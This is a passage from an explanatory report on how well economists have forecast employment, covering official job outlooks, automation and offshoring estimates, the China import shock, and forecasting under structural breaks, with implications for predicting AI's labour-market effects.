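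The outlooks were informative, but only slightly better than assuming that each occupation would keep growing as it had over the previous decade. Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss* quotes Massenkoff's explanation that jobs disappear over decades, not years. Massenkoff has since joined the AI company Anthropic. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), written there, cites the outlooks' small advantage over past trends as one reason for humility about forecasts of AI's effect on jobs.

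The Cleveland Fed's test qualifies this finding. Its economists extrapolated growth from 2009 to 2014 and found almost no relationship with growth over the next ten years (a correlation of 0.04). They used five years of data, whereas Massenkoff used ten, and their period began in a deep recession, so the trend mostly reflected which jobs were recovering. They also used data for a single state, which are noisier than national data. Extrapolation seems to need a long enough period of ordinary history to work.

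### Predictions of mass displacement

BLS fixes total employment in advance. Other researchers have estimated how much work a technology could remove without predicting what would happen to the workers. Journalists and politicians have often treated these estimates as forecasts of unemployment.

#### Computers in the 1980s

In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin used input-output tables to estimate how many workers the US would need in 2000. Leontief had won a Nobel prize for developing these tables, which BLS now uses. He and Duchin compared a future in which firms adopted computers and robots quickly with one in which firms kept 1980 technology. Both futures had the same consumer spending and other final demand, so any difference in jobs came from the technology. With fast adoption, the economy needed about 10 percent less labour, or some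 20 million fewer workers.

Employment actually rose from about 99 million in 1980 to 137 million in 2000, when unemployment was only 4 percent. That doesn't show that their estimate of labour saving was too high. At the productivity growth rates given earlier, about 1.5 percent a year until 1996 and 3 percent after that, output per hour rose by around 43 percent over the twenty years:

1.015¹⁶ × 1.03⁴ ≈ 1.43

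The labour needed for a given amount of output therefore fell by 30 percent, three times the saving that Leontief and Duchin expected from automation alone. Some of that fall would have happened without computers. Employment still rose by 38 percent, because output roughly doubled. Reading their figure as a forecast of job losses would have been a mistake even if they had predicted the technology perfectly, because that reading assumes output stays fixed.

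Leontief and Duchin did better on the mix of jobs. With fast adoption, they expected clerical workers to fall from 17.8 percent of employment in 1978 to 11.4 percent in 2000. The share in 2000 was just under 14 percent, although official definitions had changed in between. They overestimated the decline, while BLS was still projecting more secretaries.

#### Offshoring in the 2000s

When fast internet let firms buy services from abroad, the economist Alan Blinder estimated that about a quarter of US jobs could move overseas. He rated occupations by their tasks and treated jobs that need face-to-face contact or a particular location as safe. A decade later, most of the jobs he rated as vulnerable had kept growing at a healthy rate, according to Massenkoff and McCrory. As the table shows, offshoring scores explained only 6.5 percent of the variation in job growth.

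A job that could move abroad may stay for many reasons, including time zones, language, and the cost of managing people at a distance. Blinder estimated how many jobs could move, but he could not know how many firms would find it worthwhile to move them.

#### What did the 47 percent mean?

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *The Future of Employment*, a paper by Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that circulated in 2013 and appeared in a journal in 2017. With help from machine-learning experts, they labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to distinguish the two groups by features such as how much originality, negotiation or care for others a job requires, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated.

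About 47 percent of US workers were in occupations with a probability above 70 percent, as Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, explain. So the figure is a count of workers above a cut-off, and it isn't the number of jobs that Frey and Osborne expected to disappear. Imagine 100 workers, with 47 in occupations scored 0.9, 20 in occupations scored 0.5 and 33 in occupations scored 0.1. The headline would be 47 percent, but the expected share of workers in automatable occupations would be:

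(47 × 0.9) + (20 × 0.5) + (33 × 0.1) = 55.6 percent

Raising the cut-off to 95 percent would reduce the headline to zero without changing anything about the technology.

The probabilities also concern what computers could do, given enough data and effort, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs employers would automate, which depends on wages, regulation, the cost of the machines, and whether lower prices lead customers to buy more. *The future of employment revisited* (Stephany and Lorenz, 2021) omits these conditions and summarises the claim as half of US employment being automated within 20 years.

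The estimate is also sensitive to method. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used the tasks that individual workers reported doing to estimate that 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk. Stephany and Lorenz found that the choice of statistical model explains much of the difference between such studies. They found that controlling for tasks does not, although many people had concluded from the OECD paper that studying tasks instead of whole occupations gives a lower estimate.

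Frey and Osborne's scores were still useful for ranking occupations. Atalay's results imply this relationship for 2010 to 2019:

growth in share of workforce = 10.5% − (22.7% × automation score)

A group with a score of 0 would have increased its share of the workforce by 10.5 percent, and a group with a score of 1 would have lost 12.2 percent of its share. But total US employment grew by about 15 percent over those years, so even a group the researchers thought certain to be automatable would, on average, have had about as many workers at the end of the decade as at the start.

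Broady and colleagues, at the Chicago Fed and the National Bankers Association, checked a later period, 2019 to 2024. Employment fell 3 percent on average in occupations that Frey and Osborne had scored as high risk, and 6 percent in those with moderate risk. The high-risk average fell less largely because the number of fashion models rose 131 percent, and the average gives every occupation equal weight, however small. Without models, employment in the other 35 high-risk occupations also fell about 6 percent on average. The sample covers only 70 occupations, drawn from those where today's AI is either most or least useful, so it doesn't test the 47 percent estimate as a whole.

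*Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020) suggests an even weaker link between automation and job loss. It found that between 2005 and 2015, how automated or repetitive an occupation was had little bearing on its later growth. Most of the change in what Americans did at work happened within occupations. A secretary in 2015, for example, had the same job title as one in 1985 but typed far fewer of other people's letters. Forecasts that count occupations miss that kind of displacement.

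### Chinese imports: larger losses than expected

In the early 1990s, few economists worried that trade with poor countries would eliminate many American jobs. Imports from those countries were small compared with the US economy, and economists generally believed that American workers moved easily between employers, industries and regions. They expected that if a furniture factory closed, its workers would find other jobs, some in other towns, and the harm would be spread across the country as slightly lower pay for less-educated workers.

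Imports from China grew much faster than that reasoning allowed for, especially after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Chinese goods rose from 0.6 percent of US spending on manufactured goods in 1991 to 4.6 percent in 2007.

David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, in *The China Syndrome* (2013), looked for the effects in 722 local labour markets, which are areas within which people commute to work. They calculated how much competition each area faced from the industries it had specialised in before imports surged:

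exposure = sum over industries of (area's share of US jobs in the industry × growth in Chinese imports in the industry) / workers in the area

If a town had 2 percent of US furniture jobs and annual furniture imports from China rose by $10 billion, the calculation would assign the town $200 million of the increase, or $4,000 per worker if it had 50,000 workers. Simply comparing towns could mislead, because a change in American tastes might separately raise imports and hurt local factories. So the three economists used the part of import growth that matched China's sales to other rich countries, which more likely reflected China's growing ability to produce.

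"The China Syndrome", a 2013 paper by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, estimated that every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. A furniture town where imports rose by $4,000 per worker would have lost 2.4 points. In the exposed areas, unemployment rose, more people left the labour force, and pay fell outside manufacturing, but few people moved away. The paper attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition. "On the Persistence of the China Shock", a 2021 paper by the same economists, found that the damage in the worst-hit places was still visible in 2019.

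The national unemployment rate, which averaged 4.6 percent in 2007, gave little sign of this. With other co-authors, Autor, Dorn and Hanson later estimated that Chinese competition eliminated between 2.0 and 2.4 million jobs from 1999 to 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local shops, or less than 2 percent of US employment. A forecaster who looked only at national averages could have predicted them accurately without foreseeing these job losses.

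#### How many jobs did the US lose overall?

Economists mostly accept that areas exposed to Chinese imports suffered, but they still dispute the national effect on employment. Comparing places shows only how much worse one did than another. Suppose employment falls 5 percent in an exposed town and rises 2 percent in an unexposed one. The gap is 7 points, but the national effect depends on why the second town grew. If it grew because cheap Chinese parts helped its factories, the jobs it gained should be subtracted from the losses. If it would have grown 4 percent without the trade, trade reduced its employment too, and the gap understates the damage.

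*US Exports and Employment* (Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu, 2019) found that job gains from growing US exports largely offset the losses from Chinese imports. *The Impact of Chinese Trade on U.S. Employment* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2019) found that service jobs made up for lost factory jobs in places with many graduates, but not in the places that lost the most. The method is also in dispute. *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel, 2022) re-estimated the effect of Chinese imports with stricter controls for the general decline of manufacturing, and the effect shrank by about half in several versions.

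Economists still disagree about how many jobs this event eliminated, even though it ended more than a decade ago and they have excellent data on it. A forecast of total displacement from a new technology will therefore be hard to score even afterwards. The local results are firmer, and they show that economists' main mistake was overestimating how easily workers would adjust. Economists had reason to expect some factories to close, but not that so many of the workers would neither move away nor find other work.

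### Did slow change make the forecasts look good?

BLS's evaluation contains a rough measure of how fast the mix of occupations changes. Its benchmark is a forecast that every occupation would keep its 2014 share of employment until 2024. The absolute errors in that forecast add up to 21.1 percentage points across all detailed occupations. This total counts each shift twice, once where a share falls and once where another rises, so only about 10.5 percent of jobs would have had to change occupation to turn the 2014 mix into the 2024 one. The errors in BLS's own projections add up to 19.6 points, 7 percent less than the benchmark.

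The official projections that Atalay and the Cleveland Fed tested were, on the whole, for decades when the mix of occupations changed unusually slowly, which made forecasting easier. David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers, in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), found that occupational shares changed less from 1990 to 2017 than in any other period since 1880. ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017), from a think tank that favours faster technological change, used a similar method and found that occupational turnover in the two decades to 2015 was 38 percent of its level from 1950 to 2000.

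But calm alone cannot explain why extrapolation works. Massenkoff's test covers outlooks published from the 1940s to the 1990s, including some of the most turbulent decades, and extrapolating the trend was nearly as accurate as BLS's experts there too. It probably helped that changes lasted a long time. Farming fell from about 40 percent of US jobs in 1900 to about 2 percent in 2000, a decline of roughly 3 percent a year. A forecaster in any decade who assumed the decline would continue would have been right about the direction. Deming and his co-authors similarly note that steam power and electricity transformed work over decades.

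Slow decline is also easier on workers, because an occupation can shrink as people retire and fewer young people enter it. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* followed Swedish workers from 1985 to 2013 and found that those in declining occupations lost at most about 2 to 5 percent of their earnings. American towns that competed with China had much less time to adjust, and one of their main industries was shrinking all at once.

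Extrapolation fails when a trend turns, as trends recently did in retail sales and low-paid service work. BLS expected retail sales employment to stay stable, and Heppner counts the decline that began after 2014 as a major miss. According to Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market* (2025), Deming and his co-authors found that retail sales jobs fell by about a quarter as a share of employment between 2013 and 2023, which they attribute to technology. Low-paid service work grew strongly from 1980 to the early 2000s but dropped sharply from 2019. Deming listed the pandemic, higher wages and a tight job market as possible causes alongside AI. He and his co-authors see these shifts as signs that the pace of change may be picking up again.

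A trend can continue in the same direction but at a different speed. Telemarketing jobs fell about 7 percent a year between 2010 and 2019. A forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted a further fall of about 30 percent by 2024, but Broady and colleagues found that the number of telemarketers fell 51 percent.

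## Why do forecasting models fail when the economy changes?

A forecasting model can leave out important variables and still forecast about as well as it did in the past. It usually fails when the average level of the series it forecasts changes and does not return, which is called a location shift. Britain's official forecasters faced such a shift when they predicted a recovery in productivity sixteen times in a row.

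The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have built a theory of forecast failure around these shifts. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (2010), they sort forecast errors into seven sources, including omitted variables, poorly estimated relationships, inaccurate data and chance. Most of these make some forecasts too high and others too low, but a location shift makes forecast after forecast wrong in the same direction.

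In the simplified version of Okun's law, unemployment rises half a point for each point that output growth falls short of normal. Suppose normal growth has been 2 percent, and growth alternates between 3 and 1 percent. The table compares two changes that the forecaster doesn't know about. In one, each point of shortfall raises unemployment by only 0.3 points. In the other, normal growth falls to 1 percent.

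| What changed | Output growth | Forecast change in unemployment | Actual change | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker link | 3% | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Weaker link | 1% | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Lower normal growth | 3% | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Lower normal growth | 1% | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

With the weaker link between output and unemployment, the misses cancel out as long as growth stays close to normal. With lower normal growth, they add up, and after four years unemployment is 2 points below the forecast. The weaker link can still cause a large miss in a slump, even if it does little harm on average. If output fell 4 percent, the old link would predict a 3-point rise in unemployment and the weaker one a 1.8-point rise.

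Knowing the exact equation that produced the past data does not help much if the average of the data then moves. The forecasts will be wrong by the full amount of the move until the forecaster updates her estimate of the average (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016, *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*).

### Returning to the wrong average

Most models that economists fit to data over time pull their forecasts back towards a long-run average. Suppose a model assumes that unemployment returns to 4.5 percent, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each quarter:

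forecast *n* quarters ahead = 4.5 + 0.8ⁿ × (current rate − 4.5)

Suppose the true average has moved to 6.5 percent and unemployment has reached that level. The model's forecast for four quarters ahead is 4.5 + 0.8⁴ × 2, or 5.3 percent. Unemployment stays around 6.5 percent, so the forecast is about 1.2 points too low on average. The model produces the same forecast and the same error a quarter later.

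The error would have been just as large while unemployment was still rising. If the current rate is *u*, the true expected rate in four quarters is 6.5 + 0.8⁴ × (*u* − 6.5). Subtracting the forecast removes *u* altogether:

error = 2 × (1 − 0.8⁴) ≈ 1.2 points

The error depends only on the size of the shift and the forecast horizon. It is 0.4 points one quarter ahead, which a forecaster could easily mistake for noise, and almost 1.9 points three years ahead.

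In *Seeing into the Future*, Castle and Hendry call charts of such forecasts "hedgehogs" because each new forecast sticks out from the actual path like a spine. Their example is a series of two-year forecasts of US output around the financial crisis, in which forecast output kept rising while actual output fell.

Adding new data corrects the model only slowly. If unemployment was 4.5 percent for ten years and then 6.5 percent for one year, a forecaster who used the average as the normal rate would raise the estimate to only 4.7 percent. After ten years at 6.5 percent, the estimate would be 5.5 percent.

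### Should forecasters just use the latest figure?

The simplest remedy is to forecast that unemployment will stay where it is. Forecasters call methods like this robust because they adjust quickly after a shift. In the example, this forecast is 6.5 percent, which is right if the average has moved. But if the rise was temporary and the average is still 4.5 percent, unemployment will fall to 5.3 percent within a year, making the forecast 1.2 percentage points too high.

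| | Average has moved to 6.5% | Average is still 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment a year later | 6.5% | 5.3% |
| Forecast that returns to 4.5% | 5.3% (1.2 too low) | 5.3% (correct) |
| Latest-value forecast | 6.5% (correct) | 6.5% (1.2 too high) |
| Average of the two forecasts | 5.9% (0.6 too low) | 5.9% (0.6 too high) |

No rule is best in both cases, and the two cases look identical when unemployment first reaches 6.5 percent. They can be hard to tell apart even a year later. If a temporary rise faded by only 5 percent a quarter, as it might in a slow recovery, unemployment would still be 6.1 percent after a year.

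A forecaster can hedge by averaging the two forecasts. In computer simulations, Castle and Hendry found that averaging a conventional model, a robust method and a very simple statistical model often came close to the lowest error available. In the table above, averaging the two forecasts always leaves some error, but never a large one. A forecaster who sees only a 25 percent chance that the average has moved could give the latest value a weight of a quarter and forecast 5.6 percent.

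The latest figure also includes that year's random variation. Suppose again that productivity growth typically strays 1.5 points from its trend in a single year. A forecaster who knows the trend will typically miss by 1.5 points. One who repeats last year's figure will typically miss by √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.1 points, because the random variation in both years contributes to the error.

If the trend then rises by 1.2 points, roughly as it did in the computer boom, a forecaster who sticks to the old trend will typically miss by √(1.5² + 1.2²), or 1.9 points. Repeating the latest figure would still be worse, because it is more accurate than the old trend only if the shift is larger than the usual yearly variation. Castle and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a wider family of robust methods. Averaging the latest four years reduces the typical miss to about 1.7 points, but only once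 all four come after the shift.

Many forecasters compromise by adding the model's latest error to its next forecast, which is called an intercept correction. In the unemployment example, the model's forecast of 6.1 percent for the current quarter would have been 0.4 points too low. Adding 0.4 points to the next quarter's forecast raises it from 6.1 to 6.5 percent. This is one way to make the judgment the OBR's staff make about whether the part of the data their equations can't explain will persist.

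Following the latest figure goes wrong if that figure is a mistake that statisticians later revise. Castle and colleagues point out that a single new data point after a real shift looks exactly like a measurement error, but a forecaster should follow the figure if the shift is real and ignore it if it is an error.

Robust methods don't help when a shift happens after the forecast is made. In February 2020, the latest unemployment rate was as poor a guide to April's rate as any model's forecast. Clements and Hendry concede that a rule that predicts the latest value will continue follows events closely after they happen, rather than really forecasting them.

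### Lucas's critique

A latest-value rule also can't predict what would happen if a government subsidised retraining or taxed software. For that, economists need equations describing how employers and workers respond. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that these equations are unreliable for this purpose because they summarise decisions people made under the old policy, and people will decide differently under a new one.

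Lucas's example of a tax credit for buying equipment shows how much expectations can matter. Economists had estimated how much investment such credits produce by assuming that firms expected every tax change to be permanent. But a firm that expects a credit to end soon has an extra reason to buy now, before it has to pay full price. Lucas calculated that a credit that lasted about a year and returned roughly every five years would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. He expected the figure to be somewhat smaller in a more realistic model, but it was clearly too large to ignore.

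The same reasoning applies to jobs. Students who expect software to replace translators may train for something else, so the number of translators could fall before the software can do the job. An equation estimated when translation looked like a safe career would not predict this decline.

Lucas thought his critique rarely mattered for short-term forecasts, because forecasters already adjusted their equations as new data arrived. He also noted that technology can change economic relationships without any change in expectations. So his critique applies more directly to forecasts of how people would respond to an AI policy than to forecasts of what the technology itself will do.

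In Britain, the relationship between output and unemployment changed from one recession to another. According to Castle and colleagues, output fell 2 percent in the recession of the early 1990s and unemployment rose from 7 to 10 percent. In 2008–09 output fell 6 percent, but unemployment rose only from 5.5 to 8 percent. At the earlier ratio, unemployment would have risen by 9 points. Castle and colleagues suggest that more flexible pay, part-time work and self-employment helped limit the rise, along with very low interest rates, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

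Many economists responded to Lucas by modelling how people form expectations and make plans, hoping that these deeper relationships would stay stable when policy changed. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested this on American data. They found that some of the newer, forward-looking models may be less stable across changes in Federal Reserve policy than older models based on past data, which also fitted the data much better. This doesn't refute Lucas, since the newer models may have described expectations wrongly, but it means that including a theory of behaviour doesn't guarantee a stable model. They also warned that a model that stayed stable through past changes might not stay stable through a new kind of change.

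### Models that agree about the past and disagree about the future

A model can also fail when none of its relationships has changed, if the past never tested the part that now matters. For automation, that part is how easily machines can replace labour. Economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage rise in machines per worker when wages rise 1 percent relative to the cost of machines. A simple version is:

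growth in machines per worker = elasticity × growth in wages relative to machine costs + drift

The drift is the change in machines per worker that comes from technology when relative costs stay the same. Suppose that in the past, wages rose 2 percent a year relative to machine costs and machines per worker also rose 2 percent a year. An elasticity of 0.5 with a drift of 1 percent a year fits these data exactly, and so does an elasticity of 1.5 with a drift of −1 percent a year.

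Now suppose new technology makes machines much cheaper, so that relative wages rise 10 percent a year.

| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | +1% a year | −1% a year |
| Growth in machines per worker, past | 2% a year | 2% a year |
| Growth in machines per worker, future | 6% a year | 14% a year |
| Labour's share of income, past | 60% | 60% |
| Labour's share after five years | 64% | 56% |

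The models disagree even about whether workers' share of income rises or falls as machines get cheaper. With the low elasticity, employers add machines more slowly than machines get cheaper, so the owners of machines receive a smaller share of income and workers a larger one. With the high elasticity, employers add them faster, and workers' share falls.

Economists have known for decades that data on output, inputs and prices can't separate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from the effects of changing technology without further assumptions, a result called the Diamond–McFadden impossibility theorem. Many researchers assume that technology changes at a steady rate, and they typically find an elasticity below 1. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, object that this approach to the problem "simply assumes it away".

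León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, used simulated data to show that economists can separate the elasticity of substitution from biased technical change under certain conditions. But *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?* applied a related method to Canadian data and could not identify either. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012) also found that a wrong assumption about technical progress can substantially bias the estimated elasticity. An estimated elasticity below 1 is therefore weak reassurance about a technology that departs from the old trend. Even a well-measured elasticity might not apply to AI, which can do tasks that earlier machines could not.

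Models can also agree on the central forecast but disagree about how uncertain it is. Castle and Hendry forecast output from 1990 to 2030 with two models. One assumed that output always returns to a fixed trend, and the other that each shock has a permanent effect. The central forecasts were similar, but the second model's range was far wider and kept widening. If a typical yearly shock is 2 percent of output, the first model's typical error stays at about 2 percent, while the second's reaches 2 × √16, or 8 percent, after sixteen years. Almost all the outcomes up to 2016 fell inside the narrower range, and Castle and Hendry think the wider one overstated the uncertainty. But the calculation of any such range assumes that the model is correct, so the range leaves out the risk that it is wrong.

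### Three sources of error

Forecasters can fail to foresee an event, misjudge its effects, or start from a wrong picture of the present. The 2008 forecasts described earlier show all three errors. *Economic Forecasting in the Great Recession* (Stekler and Talwar, 2011) found the same errors in a monthly Wall Street Journal survey of 50 to 60 business economists. The figures published at the time showed no fall in output until the third quarter of 2008.

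#### Mismeasuring the present

Better data can reduce this error more than it can reduce the other two. Faster and more complete payroll records, for example, would have helped in 2008. Early figures are also least reliable when forecasters most need them. Druba, Castle and Hendry note in *Explaining nowcast errors* that statisticians have to revise these figures more when the economy's structure is changing.

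Better data on current unemployment helps less as forecasts look further ahead. In the model where unemployment returns to a normal rate of 4.5 percent, a half-point mistake in the current rate adds only 0.2 points to the error a year later and less than 0.1 points after two years. A mistake about the normal rate has little effect on the forecast for next quarter, but nearly all of it carries into the forecast for three years ahead. Better surveys would reduce that mistake only indirectly, because no statistical agency can measure the normal rate directly.

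#### Misjudging the effects

Better models can reduce this error if something similar has happened before. Evidence from other countries' financial crises would have improved forecasts in 2008, as Barro's calculation for the New York Fed showed. But when an event is new, the relevant evidence arrives only as it unfolds, and the forecaster still has to guess the shape of the change, such as whether it will level off soon or keep accelerating. Castle and colleagues report that, after a location shift, trying to model the change as it happens works little better than using robust methods.

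#### Failing to foresee the event

More of the usual economic data rarely helps forecasters predict a break, because the cause often lies outside the economy, as it did in 2020. Castle and colleagues set out six conditions for forecasting a break. The break must be predictable, information that would predict it must exist and be available in time, and the model must already include that information. The forecaster also needs a way to choose the right model, and the resulting forecast must be accurate enough to use.

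AI meets some of these conditions better than a pandemic does. Employment forecasters already know about it, and researchers frequently publish measurements of what it can do. But employment models estimated on past data don't include those measurements, and a forecaster who added them would have only a few years of data to estimate their effect on jobs.

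## Which ways of forecasting held up better?

No method has reliably predicted a large shock to employment. Some methods have detected one a few months sooner than most professional forecasters did, and others have produced more realistic forecast ranges once the shock was under way. Either kind of method would have helped after 2008 and 2020, when forecasters kept making errors in the same direction for several quarters.

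### Averaging forecasts that use different information

Averaging forecasts barely improves accuracy when forecasters make the same errors, as large panels of economists do, but it helps more when the forecasts draw on different information.

Barnichon and Nekarda (2012), in *The Ins and Outs of Forecasting Unemployment*, built a model from data on how many people lose and find jobs each month, which most forecasters probably weren't using. Combining its forecasts with the Survey of Professional Forecasters and a simple statistical model cut the survey's typical error by about 35 percent for the current quarter and 15 percent for the next, with smaller gains further ahead. Meyer and Tasci (2015), in *Lessons for Forecasting Unemployment in the United States*, tested a wider range of models and found that combining professional forecasts with two models of this kind beat any single approach,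 whether they estimated the weights or took a simple average.

Averaging also protects a forecaster from picking a bad model. Castle and colleagues used twelve methods to forecast Britain's annual output growth one quarter ahead from 2008 to 2011. The methods' typical errors ranged from 0.98 to 2.62 percentage points, while the average of all twelve forecasts had a typical error of 1.16 points. Four of the methods did better than the average, but nobody could have known in 2008 which four would do so.

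### Simple benchmarks and rules that restart from the latest data

*The Accuracy of Forecasts Prepared for the Federal Open Market Committee* (Chang and Hanson, 2015) compares the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts from 1997 to 2008 with three benchmarks: repeating the latest value, predicting each series from its own previous value, and averaging a set of textbook statistical models. The staff's forecasts were clearly more accurate at horizons of less than a quarter. A year ahead, at least one benchmark was typically as accurate as the staff. This comparison slightly favours the benchmarks, because a forecaster would have had to choose one of the three in advance. The staff's unemployment forecasts held up better than their inflation forecasts.

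Simple rules are even harder to beat at longer horizons. Meyer and Tasci's benchmark predicted unemployment using only its values over the previous six months. Over 1976 to 2010, none of the other models they tested was significantly more accurate two years ahead.

The rules that restart from the latest data do well after a location shift and badly without one, as the theory in the previous section predicts. Castle and colleagues tested this by adding each model's latest error to its next forecast. The table shows typical forecast errors, in percentage points, for growth one quarter ahead and unemployment one year ahead.

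| British forecast | Variables in the model | Typical miss | Typical miss after adding the latest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual output growth, 2008 to 2011 | Past growth | 1.65 | 0.98 |
| Annual output growth, 2008 to 2011 | Past growth, inflation and interest rates | 2.04 | 1.14 |
| Unemployment rate, 2009 to 2014 | Past unemployment, and real interest rates minus growth | 0.90 | 1.10 |

The correction cut the growth errors by more than 40 percent, because growth had fallen far below its old average. It made the unemployment forecasts worse, because unemployment had not shifted in the same way and the correction mostly added noise. Restart rules beat the uncorrected models in two earlier periods when British unemployment did shift, 1944 to 1949 and 1975 to 1980. Each unemployment test covers only six forecasts, so the size of the differences is not reliable.

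These rules would also have helped when British productivity growth fell short of official forecasts. In *Smooth robust multi-horizon forecasts*, Martinez, Castle and Hendry (2022) averaged recent data instead of relying on the last observation alone, which reduces the noise. Their method greatly reduced the persistent errors in the official forecasts, but they designed it knowing about the failure. In the US in 2004, extending the recent productivity boom would have produced even larger errors than those of professional forecasters.

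Economists can instead try to model the shock. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has a model of how households, firms and financial markets interact, in which trouble in the financial system depresses the economy for years. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018), in early 2011 the model predicted a very slow recovery, while the Fed's policymakers were projecting growth above 4 percent. Its growth forecasts up to early 2016 were about as accurate as private forecasters' and much more accurate than the policymakers' median projection. When the bank's economists removed the financial part from a simpler version, its forecasts got much worse, because it treated each disappointing quarter as a temporary setback. This is good evidence that understanding a shock improves forecasts of its aftermath. That understanding came too late to help in 2008, though,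 because most models of this type had no useful account of financial crises until after one had happened.

### Following people into and out of unemployment

Barnichon and Nekarda's model takes advantage of the fact that unemployment responds to layoffs and hiring with a short delay. As in the earlier example about vacancies, the unemployment rate heads towards s/(s + f), where *s* is the monthly separation rate and *f* the job-finding rate. It closes part of the gap each month:

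next month's rate = implied rate + e^−(s+f) × (current rate − implied rate)

Suppose unemployment is again 3.6 percent and *f* is 35 percent, but *s* jumps from 1.3 to 2 percent. The implied rate rises to 2/37, or 5.4 percent. Unemployment rises to about 4.2 percent after one month and 4.8 percent after three, even if layoffs don't increase further. A forecaster who sees the jump in layoffs can predict much of the rise in unemployment before it happens.

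To forecast more than a few months ahead, the model also has to predict the flows, using their recent values along with unemployment, job vacancies and new claims for unemployment insurance. Barnichon and Nekarda compared it with professional forecasters on 89 forecasts made between 1976 and 2006. The table gives typical errors in percentage points.

| Forecast for | Flow model | Fed staff | Survey of Professional Forecasters |
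|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Next quarter | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Two quarters ahead | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Three quarters ahead | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Four quarters ahead | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Only the current-quarter advantage was too large to put down to chance. Part of it came from the figures on vacancies and insurance claims, because Barnichon and Nekarda had to use later versions than forecasters had at the time. Without those figures, the model's error was still almost 20 percent smaller than the staff's for the current quarter, but no smaller for the next one. In Meyer and Tasci's test, the gains over professional forecasters also disappeared beyond the next quarter, and the professionals usually did better.

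Flow models may be useful further ahead in Europe than in the US. Barnichon and Garda (2016), in *Forecasting unemployment across countries*, applied flow models to several rich countries and found substantial improvements over professional forecasts in every country. In European countries, the improvements were especially large one year ahead, probably because workers there move between jobs and unemployment more slowly, so today's flows take longer to have their full effect. In the US, unemployment has on average closed 90 percent of the gap to the rate implied by current flows within about four months. If *s* and *f* added up to 10 percent a month, this would take almost two years.

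#### How the methods did in 2008

The Cleveland Fed's *Forecasting Unemployment in Real Time during the Great Recession* compared the survey, the Fed staff's forecast and two flow models. All four did very poorly until the recovery began. In the third quarter of 2008, none predicted unemployment above 6 percent, but it reached about 10 percent a little over a year later. The misleading early output figures described earlier also made the forecasts that relied on them less accurate.

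Barnichon and Nekarda had reported that their model did especially well in deep recessions, including this one. The two findings are compatible because Barnichon and Nekarda compared the model with a simple statistical rule over the current and next quarter, while the Cleveland Fed looked at the whole path of unemployment over the following years. Current layoffs help a forecaster predict unemployment a few months ahead, but unemployment in late 2009 depended on layoffs that hadn't happened when the forecast was made.

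Once the recession ended, the survey's forecasts were the most accurate and generally matched the data. The model based on Barnichon and Nekarda's method extended the recent rise and predicted more than 13 percent unemployment by mid-2011, when the actual rate was about 9 percent. The other flow model, which pulls its forecasts towards a long-run trend, avoided that mistake but kept underpredicting unemployment. The Cleveland Fed found that no method was best throughout.

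### Keeping models usable after spring 2020

The pandemic created a different problem for vector autoregressions, which many forecasters use to predict several series from their own and one another's recent values. Forecasters fit these models by minimising squared errors, so a month in which unemployment jumps by ten points counts thousands of times as much as a month in which it moves by 0.1. A model fitted to data that included April 2020 could produce absurd forecasts.

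Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri's *How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020* keeps the extreme months in the data and estimates how much larger than normal the typical shock was in March, April and May 2020. The model then lets the excess fade. If a month's typical shock was ten times its normal size, that month's squared errors count for a hundredth as much, so they barely affect the estimated relationships.

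In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR during a Pandemic*, Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song dropped the extreme months when they estimated their model, but still started each forecast from the latest data. The model did poorly in the second quarter of 2020, though its later forecasts were about as accurate as those in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The survey is a fairly weak benchmark, since it overestimated unemployment for much of that year.

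Lenza and Primiceri agreed that dropping the spring 2020 months could be acceptable for estimating the relationships between economic variables, but found that it led forecasters to vastly underestimate uncertainty. If shocks were ten times their normal size in May 2020 and the excess shrank by 20 percent a month, they would still be 1 + 9 × 0.8⁶, or about 3.4, times their normal size in November. Short-term forecast ranges should then have been about 3.4 times as wide as usual, but a model estimated without the spring 2020 data would have given ranges of the usual width.

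Both methods assume that the old relationships still hold once the shock passes. That was reasonable in 2020, when most laid-off workers were waiting to return to their old jobs. If a shock changed the relationships for good, a forecaster who gave those months little or no weight would discount the best evidence of the change.

### Early-warning indicators

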